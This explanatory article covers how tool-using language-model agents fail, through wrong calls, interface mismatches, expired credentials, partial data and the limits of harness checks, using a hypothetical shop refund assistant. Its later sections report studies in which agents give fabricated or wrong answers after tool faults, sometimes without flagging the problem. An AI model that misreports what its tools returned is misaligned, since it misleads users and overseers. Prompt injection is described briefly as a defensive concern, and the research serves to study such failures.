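# How language-model systems fail through their tools, permissions and data connections

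## How a language model is connected to tools, accounts and data

A large language model is a program that takes in text and generates more text. By itself it cannot look up an order, move money or send an email. To make these things possible, companies connect it to other software that reads its output, carries out the operations requested there and returns the results. The model selects which tools to use and acts on the results. Engineers call this combination of model and software an agent. Coding assistants, customer-service assistants and programs that operate a web browser all work this way.

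An agent can fail in ways that a plain chatbot cannot, even without an attacker. The model may request the wrong operation, a login may give more access than the job requires, or a stored record may be out of date. A payment may be impossible to reverse once it is sent.

How much harm an agent's misbehavior causes depends largely on its tools. Stein (2026) writes in *How are AI agents used?* that the tools determine whether the model's tendency to misbehave can turn into a harmful action. Stein catalogued 177,436 publicly available agent tools and sorted them by what they do. Tools that change something, by editing a file, sending an email or making a payment, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein estimated use from download counts, so the figures may include tools that agents rarely or never called.

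### One request, step by step

The software around the model is called the harness. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness. The harness writes the model's input, processes its output, calls the tools and tracks the task's progress.

A hypothetical online shop has a support assistant with an order lookup, a refund tool, an email tool and a searchable index of the shop's policy documents. A customer writes that she has returned an unused kettle she bought seven weeks ago and would like a refund.

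The harness first assembles the text that the model will receive, which has to fit in the context window (the text a model can take into account at one time). It includes the shop's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of each tool, and the customer's message. Real harnesses often add more. The one in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) builds its system prompt from a persona, stored memory, usage notes for each tool, facts about the computer it runs on, behavioural rules and task-specific skills. A tool description is short. It contains a name, a sentence or two on what the tool does, and a schema, which is a formal list of the arguments the tool accepts and their types. The model does not receive the code behind the tool, so it has to guess if the description leaves out something important.

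The model then generates either an answer or a tool call, a structured request to run a function, command or API operation. (An API is the interface through which one program uses another.) For the kettle, the model first requests a search of the policy index, and the harness returns a document that allows refunds for 60 days. Next it requests the order, and the record shows a purchase 49 days ago, a price of €38 and a parcel back in the warehouse. So the model requests a refund. In the format that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* lays out for developers, the request looks like this:

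```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "call_0192",
  "name": "refund_order",
  "input": {
    "order_id": "A-1047",
    "amount": 38.00,
    "currency": "EUR",
    "reason": "returned within 60 days"
  }
}
```

No money has moved yet, because the request is only text. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, "The model never runs anything on its own." The harness has to extract the tool's name and arguments and determine what to do with them. It can check that the tool exists, that the arguments fit the schema, that the shop permits the operation, and whether a person must approve it first. Suppose the shop allows refunds of up to €100 automatically and holds larger ones for an employee. The kettle refund is within the limit, so it doesn't need an employee's approval.

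Two recent harness designs show why this gap between request and execution matters. *Agentao* (2026) gives each call a stable identifier, like `call_0192` above, so that an engineer can later match the call's permission decision, output and log entry. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), which deals with coding agents, treats every tool call as an untrusted request. The model reads its operator's instructions and strangers' text in the same context window, and a stranger's text may contain a prompt injection (words placed there so that the model treats them as an instruction). The harness therefore checks the call against permissions stored outside the conversation, where nothing in the context window can alter them.

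To carry out the refund, the harness contacts the shop's payment company and presents a credential, which is a key, token or login that gives an agent access to a system. Each credential has a permission scope, the operations and records it allows. This scope can differ from the harness's own rules. The shop's €100 limit exists only in its harness, so if the payment key allows refunds of any size, the payment company will accept a €5,000 request from anything that holds the key. Security engineers advise giving a program only the access its task requires, a principle called least privilege.

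The payment company replies, and the harness turns the reply into text for the model:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_result",
  "tool_use_id": "call_0192",
  "content": "Refund R-5531 accepted: 38.00 EUR to original card.",
  "is_error": false
}
```

That line is the model's only evidence that the refund went through, since the model cannot inspect the bank account. If the harness had returned the same line after a failed payment, the model would most likely have told the customer that her money was on its way.

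The harness appends the result to the context and runs the model again. The model then requests an email to the customer. After the next result, it writes a closing reply instead of another tool call, which ends the loop. The kettle example took four calls, but a coding agent may repeat the loop hundreds of times in one session, which can fill the context window. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* checks how full the context window is after each tool result and compacts earlier material once it passes a set threshold.

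Some tools run outside the deploying company's own software. Anthropic, for example, runs web search on its own servers. The search usually finishes and returns its results to the model before the customer's application receives any response, so a check in the shop's harness would usually come too late to stop it.

### The Model Context Protocol

Without a shared format, developers have to write separate connecting code for each pairing of harness and tool. The most widely used shared format is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP server is a small program that offers one or more tools, such as a calendar or a payment service. The harness gets a list of the tools' names, descriptions and schemas from the server and passes it to the model. When the model requests a tool, the harness sends a call to the server and gets a result back. *The 2026-07-28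 Specification* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports that developers download the main MCP software kits close to half a billion times a month. In *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest (and inspired mcp-explorer and datasette-mcp)*, the software developer Willison (2026) considers MCP tools easier to audit and control than the common alternative, an open command line with internet access.

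The protocol standardises the connection but leaves many of the precautions to whoever builds on it. Its specification page, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, but does not require any particular way of involving one. The handling of credentials is also unresolved. The protocol's lead maintainers, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), write in *The New MCP Roadmap* that its authorisation still assumes a person approving access in a browser, while more and more callers are agents running in a data centre for someone who is absent. The shop's assistant, which answers customers at three in the morning, is one such agent. The maintainers want a standard identity for these agents to replace pasted keys and long-lived tokens.

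### What an agent can read and change

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) worked with about 140 experts on ways to classify agent tools. Its *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, published in August 2025, includes a grid that sorts systems by whether their tools can only read or can also change things ("write"), and by whether somebody vouches for the contents of the environment they work in.

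| | Read only | Constrained write | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trusted environment** | Retrieval-augmented generation | Use of a specific application or API | Coding agent in a trusted repository |
| **Untrusted environment** | Deep research | Browser use | Computer use |

In retrieval-augmented generation, the software searches a stored collection and puts the passages it finds into the context window. Deep research works similarly but searches the open web. In computer use, the model controls a whole desktop by mouse and keyboard.

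The shop assistant's order lookup and policy search belong in the read-only column. Read-only tools can still cause harm. For example, a lookup that returns the wrong customer's address can lead to a privacy breach if the model repeats it. The refund tool is a constrained write because all it can do with the account is return money for an existing order. The email tool's category depends on how the shop set it up. It is also constrained if it sends only to the address on the order, but it is closer to the right-hand column if the model can fill in any address and any text. With the more limited email tool, the assistant as a whole is a constrained-write system, because a single tool that can write moves it out of the first column.

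The row is harder to settle. The shop's staff maintain the order database and the policy documents, but customers type the delivery notes in those orders and the messages that start every conversation. *Authority Is Not a String* counts the user's request as trusted, which makes sense for a developer working on her own project. A shop's customer, however, is a stranger with an interest in the outcome. The assistant therefore belongs in the trusted row for its databases and in the untrusted row for much of the text inside them. A deployer who records only the trusted row will underestimate what can reach the model.

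### Fault, event and loss

The kettle refund was a mistake. In the spring the shop had cut its return period from 60 days to 30, and nobody had removed the old document from the index.

A fault is a defect or unsuitable condition in some part of the system, here the outdated document. The harmful event occurs when the system does something it should not, here refunding a purchase on day 49. The loss is the resulting harm to somebody, here the €38 the shop loses.

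Counting faults, counting events and adding up losses can give very different accounts of the same assistant. The old document might sit in the index for months without causing a wrong refund, as long as nobody asks about a purchase between 31 and 60 days old. If it does cause one, an employee might notice and cancel the refund before the payment company pays out, so the event causes almost no loss. Or the same fault might produce three hundred events over a holiday weekend.

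Other publications make similar distinctions in different terms. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing the files on people's computers. It labels 158 of them incidents, with confirmed harm; 49 exploits, where somebody had demonstrated a path of attack; and 83 weaknesses, which are flaws with no demonstrated impact. A weakness is therefore a fault for which nobody has yet shown an event. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, IMDA, separates an erroneous action, such as booking a medical appointment on the wrong date, from the outcome for the patient's health.

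### Four parties and a correct model

Four parties were involved in the kettle refund. The model developer trained and supplies the model. Tool providers supply the harness, connectors, APIs or infrastructure that the model acts through; for the shop, these are a support-software firm and the payment company. The shop is the deployer. It put the assembled system to use, gave it a payment key and filled the policy index. The user is the customer who asked for the refund. IMDA divides the middle of this chain into platform providers, tooling providers and system providers, and notes that one organisation may hold several roles. Anthropic, a model developer, is also a tool provider when it runs a web search on its own servers. A shop that wrote its own harness would be both a tool provider and a deployer.

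The model in this story did its part correctly. It searched for the policy, compared the date with the limit it found, and requested the right amount for the right order. A more capable model would probably have done the same, unless the new policy was also in the index and the search returned both. The model works from whatever text the harness gives it, and other software determines what its output does, so errors can enter through that text or that software.

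The reports that Zhong and colleagues collected suggest that this is common, at least for agents that work on files. They counted the model among the causes in 168 of the 290 reports and the harness in 218. They counted both in at least 96 reports, and they did not count the model in 122. These numbers do not give an accident rate, because the reports come from people who chose to publish them and the total includes the 83 weaknesses. The harness figure also includes many cases in which the model requested something harmful and a safeguard failed to stop it, so the harness did not start the trouble in all 218.

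In one group of 28 reports, the user had given an explicit instruction, but the harness dropped it when compacting the context of a long session. Zhong and colleagues note that a better model alone cannot solve this, because the instruction is no longer in the text the model receives.

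## Wrong tool calls and mismatched interfaces

In the kettle refund, every request the model wrote named a real tool and gave it correct arguments. Many requests fail earlier than that. The model may pick the wrong tool or copy an order number wrongly. Or it may write a sensible request that the receiving software reads differently. The shop assistant could make any of these errors:

| Error | Example in the shop | Does a check against the schema catch it? |
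|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable tool | The customer wants to swap a kettle for a blue one, and the model calls `refund_order` | No |
| Nonexistent tool | The model calls `exchange_order`, which the shop never built | Yes |
| Wrong argument name | `order_number` in place of `order_id` | Yes |
| Wrong argument type | The amount arrives as the text "38 euros", where the tool expects a number | Yes |
| Wrong argument value | Order A-1074 in place of A-1047 | Rarely |
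| Missing prerequisite call | The model requests a refund without looking up the order | No |
| Repeated call | The model looks up the same order six times | No, but the harness can compare calls |
| Bad formatting | A missing bracket makes the request unreadable | Yes, the harness cannot even parse it |

For errors marked "yes" in the last column, the harness can reject the request before anything runs. It returns an error message, ideally with the valid names or types, and the model tries again. This takes a little time and usually costs no money.

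A wrong value is more dangerous because the request looks fine. Order A-1074 exists and the schema accepts any text, so the refund goes to a stranger. To catch this, the harness has to check the shop's records to confirm that the order belongs to the customer in the conversation. It could also enforce the missing lookup by refusing to refund any order the model has not yet read.

Choosing an unsuitable tool and inventing one also have different causes. *CRITICTOOL* (2025), a test of how well models notice and correct such mistakes, attributes the first to a wrong goal or a misunderstanding of what the tool is for. It attributes the second to a misread task or a failure to recognise which tools are available. A clearer tool description might prevent the unwanted refund, and a reminder of the available tools should be enough to prevent the call to `exchange_order`.

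Sometimes the customer never supplies a value the tool needs, as when she writes "please refund my order" without giving the order number. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, describes a 2024 test, NoisyToolBench, in which models tended to make up a plausible value instead of asking for it. An invented order number will probably fail the lookup, but the tool will accept an invented return reason.

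### From ToolScan to the tests of 2026

Early tests of tool use mostly reported a success rate without explaining the failures. In *ToolScan*, Kokane, Zhu and colleagues (2024) sorted the failures into seven types: too few calls, wrong argument values, wrong argument names, wrong argument types, repeated calls, invented function names and invalid formatting. They took questions about films, patents, sport and other subjects from existing tests and had GPT-4 make them more complicated. This produced 600 questions, of which they kept about 150 after filtering. People then marked the acceptable ways to reach each answer.

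The best model, a GPT-4 version from January 2024, completed 73% of the questions. The most common error was making too few calls. When asked for details of the film *Endgame* and the US services that stream it, GPT-4 looked up the film but not the streaming services. Models also mixed up tools with similar names and ignored part of the question. Some left out optional arguments, such as a sort order or a limit on results, so the tool used its defaults.

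Small models not trained in function calling got stuck repeating an identical call even when it kept failing. They also tended to omit necessary calls, and Kokane and colleagues think the repetition often causes the omission. That seems plausible, since a model that uses all its allowed steps on one call has none left for the others.

These results are now out of date. MCP Atlas is a set of 1,000 tasks that require a model to chain tools from 36 real MCP servers. In June 2026, CodingFleet's *MCP Atlas Leaderboard* (2026) listed Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash at 83.6% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 83.3%. Each company used its own harness, so the 0.3-point gap doesn't show that either model is better.

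Tasks that span many applications are harder. According to Agentpedia, Claude Fable 5 completed 61.7% of Toolathlon, a set of 108 tasks in 32 applications. The same model scored 17.1% on AutomationBench, which simulates office work across several programs. Its successor, Fable 5.1, scored 31.4%, as Fame Systems' *Claude Fable 5.1 Tops the Benchmarks but Stays Expensive* (2026) reported in September.

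The current version of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard gives 40% of the weight to agentic tasks such as web search and memory, and 30% to multi-turn conversations. LLM Reference's *BFCL* listed 56 model variants on 26 October 2026, with scores from 7.2 to 77.5. Albayaydh and colleagues note that the leading models did well on single-turn tasks in an earlier edition, but much worse when they had to keep track of earlier turns or decide whether to call a tool at all.

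None of these figures measures how often models call tools correctly. A task on AutomationBench can fail because the model chose the wrong tool, misread a result or overlooked an instruction. The scores do suggest that the best models now rarely have trouble writing one valid call but still often fail to finish a long job.

A dedicated function-calling mode produces better-formatted calls, but models using it still make other errors. According to figures cited by Albayaydh and colleagues, in the part of the Berkeley tests that requires several function calls, these models made the wrong number of calls about 77.5 times on average, compared with 21 times for models that worked from ordinary prompts.

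### When the two sides of an interface disagree

An interface is an agreement between two pieces of software about what one sends and the other accepts. An agent has interfaces between the model and the harness, between the harness and each tool, and between each tool and the database or company it relies on. A schema mismatch occurs when the two sides of an interface expect data of different shape, type or meaning.

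Suppose the shop's refund tool sends amounts in euros, but the payment company's API expects cents. The tool sends 38 for a €38 refund, and the customer receives €0.38. A type check won't catch the error, because both systems use a number for the amount.

Many mismatches appear only after a system has worked for months. The harness depends on libraries and outside services whose maintainers release new versions on their own schedule. Engineers call this growing mismatch dependency drift. If the payment company had accepted euros until March and switched to cents in April, the shop's code would have become wrong without anybody at the shop changing it. Pinning each library to a fixed version helps with code that the shop installs, but it does little for an outside API, where the provider decides when the old version stops. For the API, the shop needs a test that sends a small refund through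 the provider's test system and checks that the amount that comes out matches the amount that went in.

The tool's description is also part of the interface, because the model has no other information about how to use the tool. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) collected bug reports from GitHub, a code-sharing site, and earlier research on tool-calling failures. In one report, a misleading description of a filter caused a tool for NetBox, a network inventory program, to return every record without an error. In another, the description of a Grafana log-search tool included the time "1h ago", which the tool's own parser rejected. OpenAI's agent software could freeze when two MCP servers offered tools with the same name. Such reports prove that a fault exists, but they are mostly about frameworks, the shared code on which developers build agents, and they give little idea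 of how often customers lose anything.

Zhou and colleagues turned this material into 22 kinds of disturbance and applied them to 199 tool-use problems. They tested 21 models, nearly all of them open models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of 2026. The damage depended heavily on where the disturbance was:

- Typing errors and rewordings in the question or the descriptions cost every model less than 5 percentage points of accuracy.
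- A second tool with the same name as the correct one, or with a similar function, typically cost 10 to 20 points.
- Misleading names and misleading information about a tool's cost or speed cost about 40 points.
- An error message in reply to the first call cost about 30 points.

The small effect of typing errors is unsurprising, since language models have read a great deal of badly typed text. The 40-point drop came from a test that offered models two similar tools, one of which had a name ending in something like "Fast" or "Budget" and a description that listed a higher cost. Models often relied on the name. If a shop offered both `refund_order` and `refund_fast`, models might likewise choose between them by name, regardless of what the descriptions said.

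Some of that drop reflects bad information more than bad judgement, because in several variants the correct tool had the misleading description, and a careful person might also have avoided that tool. Size did not help much. The 32-billion-parameter version of LoopTool, a model trained for tool use, lost 51 points to misleading names and descriptions, while the 8-billion-parameter version lost 43. OpenAI's o4-mini, the only closed model in the test, lost 33. These numbers don't measure the error rate of current frontier models, but they are a good reason to rename confusing tools before buying a larger model.

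### An expired token and a wrong date

Some faults are entirely in the code around the model. Expired tokens are a common example, and the problem is usually in the renewal step.

Suppose the assistant tracks returned parcels through the carrier's API. The carrier gives the harness a pair of credentials, an access token and a refresh token. The access token works for an hour, and the harness later exchanges the refresh token for a new pair. The carrier accepts each refresh token only once.

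1. At three in the morning the access token expires.
2. Two customers ask about parcels in the same second. The harness handles each conversation in a separate process, and both processes find the token expired.
3. Both send the same refresh token to the carrier. The carrier answers one with a new pair and rejects the other.
4. The rejected process carelessly saves its empty result over the new pair.
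5. Every tracking call now fails as unauthorised until an engineer logs in again.

The model cannot fix this. It can tell customers that tracking is down, retry forever, or make up a delivery status. The fix belongs in the harness, where one process should renew the token while the others wait, and a failed renewal should never overwrite a working credential. Some services are stricter than this carrier, treating a reused refresh token as a sign of theft and cancelling the new token pair as well. A developer who tests alone for twenty minutes won't see the fault, because it occurs only when the token has expired and two customers are using the system at once.

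A wrong date conversion is harder to notice. Python, which much agent software is written in, has time values with a time zone and time values without one, and it raises an error if a program subtracts one kind from the other. Removing the time zone is the quick way to get rid of the error.

Suppose a customer in Paris buys a toaster at 00:30 on 2 June. The database stores the time as 22:30 on 1 June, because it uses universal time (UTC), which is two hours behind Paris in summer. The order tool drops the UTC label and returns "1 June, 22:30". On 2 July the customer asks for a refund. By the shop's calendar this is day 30, the last day of the new return period. The model subtracts 1 June from 2 July, gets 31 days and refuses the refund.

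The subtraction is correct, the date has a valid format, and no error message appears. The fault is also hard to notice because it affects only orders placed in the first two hours of the day and returned on the final day. A better tool would return the time with its zone. Better still, it would calculate the number of days itself and return 30, since properly written code does this reliably.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

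Even a small chance of error per call matters when a task needs many calls. If each of *n* calls independently succeeds with probability *p*, the probability that all of them succeed is *pⁿ*. The kettle refund needed four calls. At 99% per call, all four succeed about 96% of the time. For a task of 50 calls, that falls to about 61%, so roughly four in ten such tasks contain at least one failed call.

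| Success per call | 4 calls | 50 calls | 300 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 81% | 8% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 96% | 61% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 95% | 74% |

By the same formula, each call must succeed about 99.8% of the time for all 50 calls to succeed together 90% of the time. This partly explains how a model can write almost every call correctly and still do badly on office tasks with many steps.

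This is only a rough guide, though, first because agents recover from some failed calls. If an agent notices and repairs a share *r* of its failed calls, the chance that a call ends well rises from *p* to 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). With *p* at 99% and *r* at 80%, that chance is 99.8%, and the 50-call task succeeds about 90% of the time instead of 61%.

The value of *r* depends on the error. A misspelled argument name produces an error message, and a competent model will usually fix it on the next try. A refund to order A-1074 produces a confirmation, so *r* is close to zero unless something else compares the order with the customer. As models get better at repairing the errors they can see, a larger share of the remaining errors will be ones that produce no error message.

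Zhou and colleagues measured how well models recover from tool errors by intercepting the first call and returning an error, such as a timeout or an expired login. A model with three billion parameters, trained for tool use, solved 64% of the problems without an injected error and only 32% with one. In 47% of its failures, it wrote text instead of making another call, often saying that the tool seemed to have failed. In the other 53%, it made another call with the wrong name or arguments.

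The same small base model, when trained on problems with confusing names, descriptions and wording but no error messages, gave up less often and solved 41% of the problems after an error. It also made slightly more wrong calls, about 462 against 428. For a lookup tool, the gain outweighs the extra wrong calls. Persistence is riskier with a refund tool, because a call that timed out may already have issued the refund. The benchmark gives full credit for trying again.

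The formula also assumes that calls fail independently, but failures often share a cause. Suppose one session in a hundred starts with a broken tool description that makes every call in that session fail, and nothing else goes wrong. The average call still succeeds 99% of the time, but 99% of 50-call tasks also succeed, rather than the 61% the formula predicts. The other 1% fail however often the agent retries.

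Repeated runs of whole tasks show this kind of clustering. *FAMA* (Saeidi, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested open models on simulated customer-service conversations, with another language model playing the customer. Qwen2.5-72B completed 43.5% of the retail tasks in an average run and 20.9% in all five runs. If every run of every task had been independent and had the same odds of success, it would have completed only about 1.6% of the tasks all five times. Its success therefore depended heavily on the task. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, completed 32% of the airline tasks in an average run and 26% in all five, so rerunning a failed task rarely helps a model like this.

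Dependence between calls can also make long tasks fail more often than the formula predicts, because *p* may fall as a session goes on. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which web agents completed 40 to 50% of short tasks but fewer than 10% of the same tasks inside a longer history, even though the necessary information was still in the context window. The agents lost track of the goal and got stuck in loops. A deployer whose tasks take 50 calls therefore learns more from running a few hundred complete tasks than from measuring the success rate of single calls and raising it to the fiftieth power.

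## Failed calls and incomplete results

A correct tool call can still return less than the agent needs. The service behind the tool may be down, a search may find nothing, or the reply may contain only the first part of a long list.

Suppose the shop gives a discount to customers who have spent at least €500 in the calendar year, and its assistant has a tool called `list_orders` to check this. A café owner asks whether she qualifies. She has placed 34 orders this year, worth €655, so she does.

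If a customer asks about her order while the order service is down, the tool returns an error such as "503 Service Unavailable". The model can try again, use another tool, or tell her it cannot check at the moment. Telling her is an honest failure because she knows she hasn't got an answer and can ask again later.

Now suppose the service works but returns at most 20 orders per request, with no indication that it left out the other 14. The model adds up the 20 orders, gets €412, and tells her that she is €88 short of the discount. This is a silent failure, meaning one after which the system reports success or states a wrong result as fact. The shop's logs show a successful call and a polite reply, so nobody will notice the error unless she adds up her own receipts.

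An empty reply is hard to interpret. If a search for a customer's orders returns nothing, it could mean that she has no orders, that the model searched for the wrong email address, or that the tool had no permission to look. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 silent failures in a personal-assistant system run by one person, including a backup that failed for 60 days. The operating system was blocking both the backup and the commands used to diagnose it. Those commands returned nothing, and the diagnosis software recorded this as normal.

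Real services often return partial data without any warning. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, sent test requests to 15 public research APIs. When they asked for more records per page than the service allowed, 6 of the 14 APIs on which they could test this returned fewer records than requested, with a success code and no error. Ten of the 15 ignored at least one misspelt or misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count, which was 691 times too large in the worst case.

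*Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) examined 15 scientific databases that agents can use as tools. One search tool returned at most 1,000 records from a collection of more than 61,000. The researchers confirmed 91 failures in 198 test cases and traced 77 of them to the API or to the code connecting it to the agent. The agent generally told the user about a refused login or an unavailable service, but often didn't mention that a list might be cut short. These results don't give a general failure rate for tools, because the researchers chose databases whose documentation already suggested a problem.

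### Nine faults in 30 tasks

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, deliberately broke tools to find out which faults lead to honest failures and which to wrong answers. In their test environment, RetryRealistic, agents use eight tools to work with real files with real access permissions, small databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. Each of the 30 tasks has a known answer and a second way to reach it if the first fails. The minimum number of calls needed ranges from two to seven, depending on the task.

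In every faulted run, the test software made one particular call fail in one of nine ways. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases were temporary, so a retry had a 50% chance of working. The other six were permanent, so the agent had to find another way to get the data or report that it was unavailable.

The test covered four models: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each did 525 faulted runs, for 2,100 in total. Claude Opus 5.5 compared every final answer with the known correct answer and marked it as fabricated if it asserted a wrong or unsupported value. The label "honest failure" covered reports that the data was unavailable, but also runs that ended with no result, so it is sometimes generous.

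| Model | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |

Claude Haiku recovered almost as often as DeepSeek, but it fabricated more than three times as often. A deployer who compared only their success rates would think the two models were about equally safe.

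The results also varied widely with the kind of fault:

| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Command failed | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
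| Not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

Agents that were denied access rarely finished the task, but they usually said so. Those that received only part of the data finished far more often but also gave far more wrong answers. In one run, the agent reported total revenue "across all rows" of 32,000, although it had received only half of the rows and the true total was 48,750. The 38.3% figure probably understates the danger, because in 84 of the 307 runs where the partial-data fault was triggered, the test software could not shorten the reply (a single row, for example), so the fault changed nothing.

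Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault affects whether a run ends in fabrication more than the model does. The difference is real but modest, with the type of fault explaining about 6% of the variation and the model about 4%. Most of the variation came from other sources, presumably the individual tasks and chance.

### Silent ingestion

Kaynar and colleagues found a pattern they call silent ingestion, in which the agent accepts faulty data as valid the first time it receives it, without retrying or flagging a problem, and bases its answer on that data. This differs from the pattern one might expect, in which the agent makes up an answer after several failed attempts, when it is running out of steps. In 91% of the runs in which a partial-data or malformed-output fault occurred, the agent repeated the affected call at most once.

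They also report that agents fabricated in 7.0% of runs when they retried a visibly failing call three or more times, compared with 20.7% when they retried once or never. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the second group includes all the partial-data runs, in which the call returned a shortened list and did not visibly fail. Among runs with denied access or a required login, the fabrication rate stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried. Retrying is therefore more likely to be a sign that the agent has noticed a problem than a way to prevent fabrication.

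A second experiment by Kaynar and colleagues gives better evidence because it changed only what the tool returned and kept the task, the affected call and the persistence of the fault the same. They ran 27 tasks with all four models, three times each.

| What the tool returned | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial data | 35.2% | 22.8% | 42.0% |
| A valid but empty result | 19.8% | 24.7% | 55.6% |
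| A message that the data was unavailable | 16.0% | 23.5% | 60.5% |

In this test, models fabricated less often when the tool denied the request than when it returned partial data. Only the content of the reply changed, so it must have caused the difference. DeepSeek fabricated in 25% of the runs with partial data and in none of those with a denial. The smallest Llama model fabricated in 37% of runs with partial data and 33% with a denial, so a clear denial does little to help a model that often fabricates in either case.

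*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured whether agents notice tool faults. It tested a reasoning version and an ordinary version of each of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 on 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or managing files. In the loud conditions, a tool timed out, disappeared or rejected a renamed argument. In the quiet condition, the call succeeded but returned a wrong result, for example because the test software had changed a number by 20 to 60% or dropped an item from a list.

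Agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials with a loud failure and 58.8% of trials with a quiet one. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the call had worked, so some of the 58.8% probably reflects general suspicion. However, agents that noticed a problem but didn't mention it were counted as not noticing, which makes the figures understate how often agents noticed.

The quiet faults barely affected what the agents did to the files and bookings. Agents reached the same end state as in a fault-free run 60.4% of the time, compared with 63.3% for two fault-free runs of the same task. The café owner's account was also unchanged after her request. Kraishan cautions that a wrong value still changes what an agent tells the user, even when the agent only reads it.

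Wu describes a production case in which a logging mistake hid failed calls from the next step. A nightly job collected notes for a model to summarise, but the mistake saved the text of several "HTTP Error 400" messages where the notes should have been. The model wrote an analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the system sent it out as a routine digest. The system had 4,286 automated tests, but Wu estimates that people found about 70% of its silent failures by reading the output.

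### Checks, instructions and visible reasoning

Kaynar and colleagues tried several remedies. In the most elaborate, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, supervised the agent after an error appeared and sent it corrections. Before the agent could submit its answer, ordinary code checked whether the answer's main figures appeared in the tool outputs. If the answer was a sum, average or count, the code recalculated it from the rows the agent had retrieved. The supervising model then checked only whether the answer addressed the question. If a check failed, the agent could revise its answer once.

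An earlier version only asked the supervising model whether an answer was fabricated. The supervising model rejected almost as many correct answers (39) as wrong ones (46), because it had no way to determine the right answer either.

The other two tests were simpler. One added an instruction to report missing data and state only values that came from a tool. The other stopped the agents from writing out their reasoning before each action, to see whether doing so had been helping.

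| Condition | Fabricated, all faults | Fabricated, partial data |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 17.3% | 38.3% |
| Supervisor and all answer checks | 10.8% | 32.1% |
| Answer checks in code only | 13.4% | 40.7% |
| Honesty instruction | 13.7% | 40% |
| Written reasoning removed | 25.6% | 52% |

With the supervisor and all its checks, the share of correct answers also rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. Claude Haiku was an exception. It fabricated less, but its share of correct answers fell by 5.7 points.

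The results in the right-hand column are less encouraging. In the café owner's case, code that recalculates the total from the 20 orders gets €412, the same as the model, so the answer passes. The honesty instruction doesn't help because the model took every figure from a tool rather than inventing it. The supervisor started only after an error, and it never acted in 224 of 324 partial-data runs.

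Written reasoning reduced fabrication on partial data. It gives the model a chance to flag that exactly 20 orders is a suspicious number. But the ordinary runs already included written reasoning, and the agents still fabricated in 38.3% of those with partial data.

Models trained to reason at length are not necessarily better at noticing faults. In the Loud/Quiet tests, the reasoning versions noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than the ordinary versions, though only the Qwen pair showed a clear difference by itself. Kraishan also added an instruction for two of the models to check the result of every call, and their detection of quiet faults went from 60.6% to 59.6%.

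None of the models that Kaynar and colleagues tested as agents is among the strongest available now, and the rates for those could be quite different. Dip and colleagues found that newer models also make errors. They gave agents a catalogue of 400 records and asked how many matched two or three conditions, while the server silently ignored a condition or made a similar error. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna reported a wrong count in 59 to 89% of the runs with a fault. Sol did worst, although it answered 98.6% of the tasks correctly when there was no fault. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which the study did not include. The faults were also unusually hard for the agents to detect, because the server returned only a number and they could not inspect the records behind it.

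### Evidence from outside the reply

If a reply looks perfectly normal, the harness has to find evidence somewhere else. Dip and colleagues had it send extra queries and compare the counts. For any condition B,

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

where N is the number of matching records. Suppose the model asks how many of the café owner's 34 orders she returned, and the service ignores the word "returned". It will answer 34. It will also answer 34 when the harness asks how many she did not return, and since 34 + 34 is not 34, the harness knows that something is wrong.

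Warning the models about a suspect result did little to prevent wrong counts. Seven open models gave wrong counts in 74.0% of faulted runs with no check, and in 70.1% when the harness attached a warning to the result. Many of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. Allowing the models to answer that the count "cannot be determined" lowered the rate to 18.2%, though it ranged from 0 to 59% across models. When the harness withheld the number, 1.7% of the answers were wrong.

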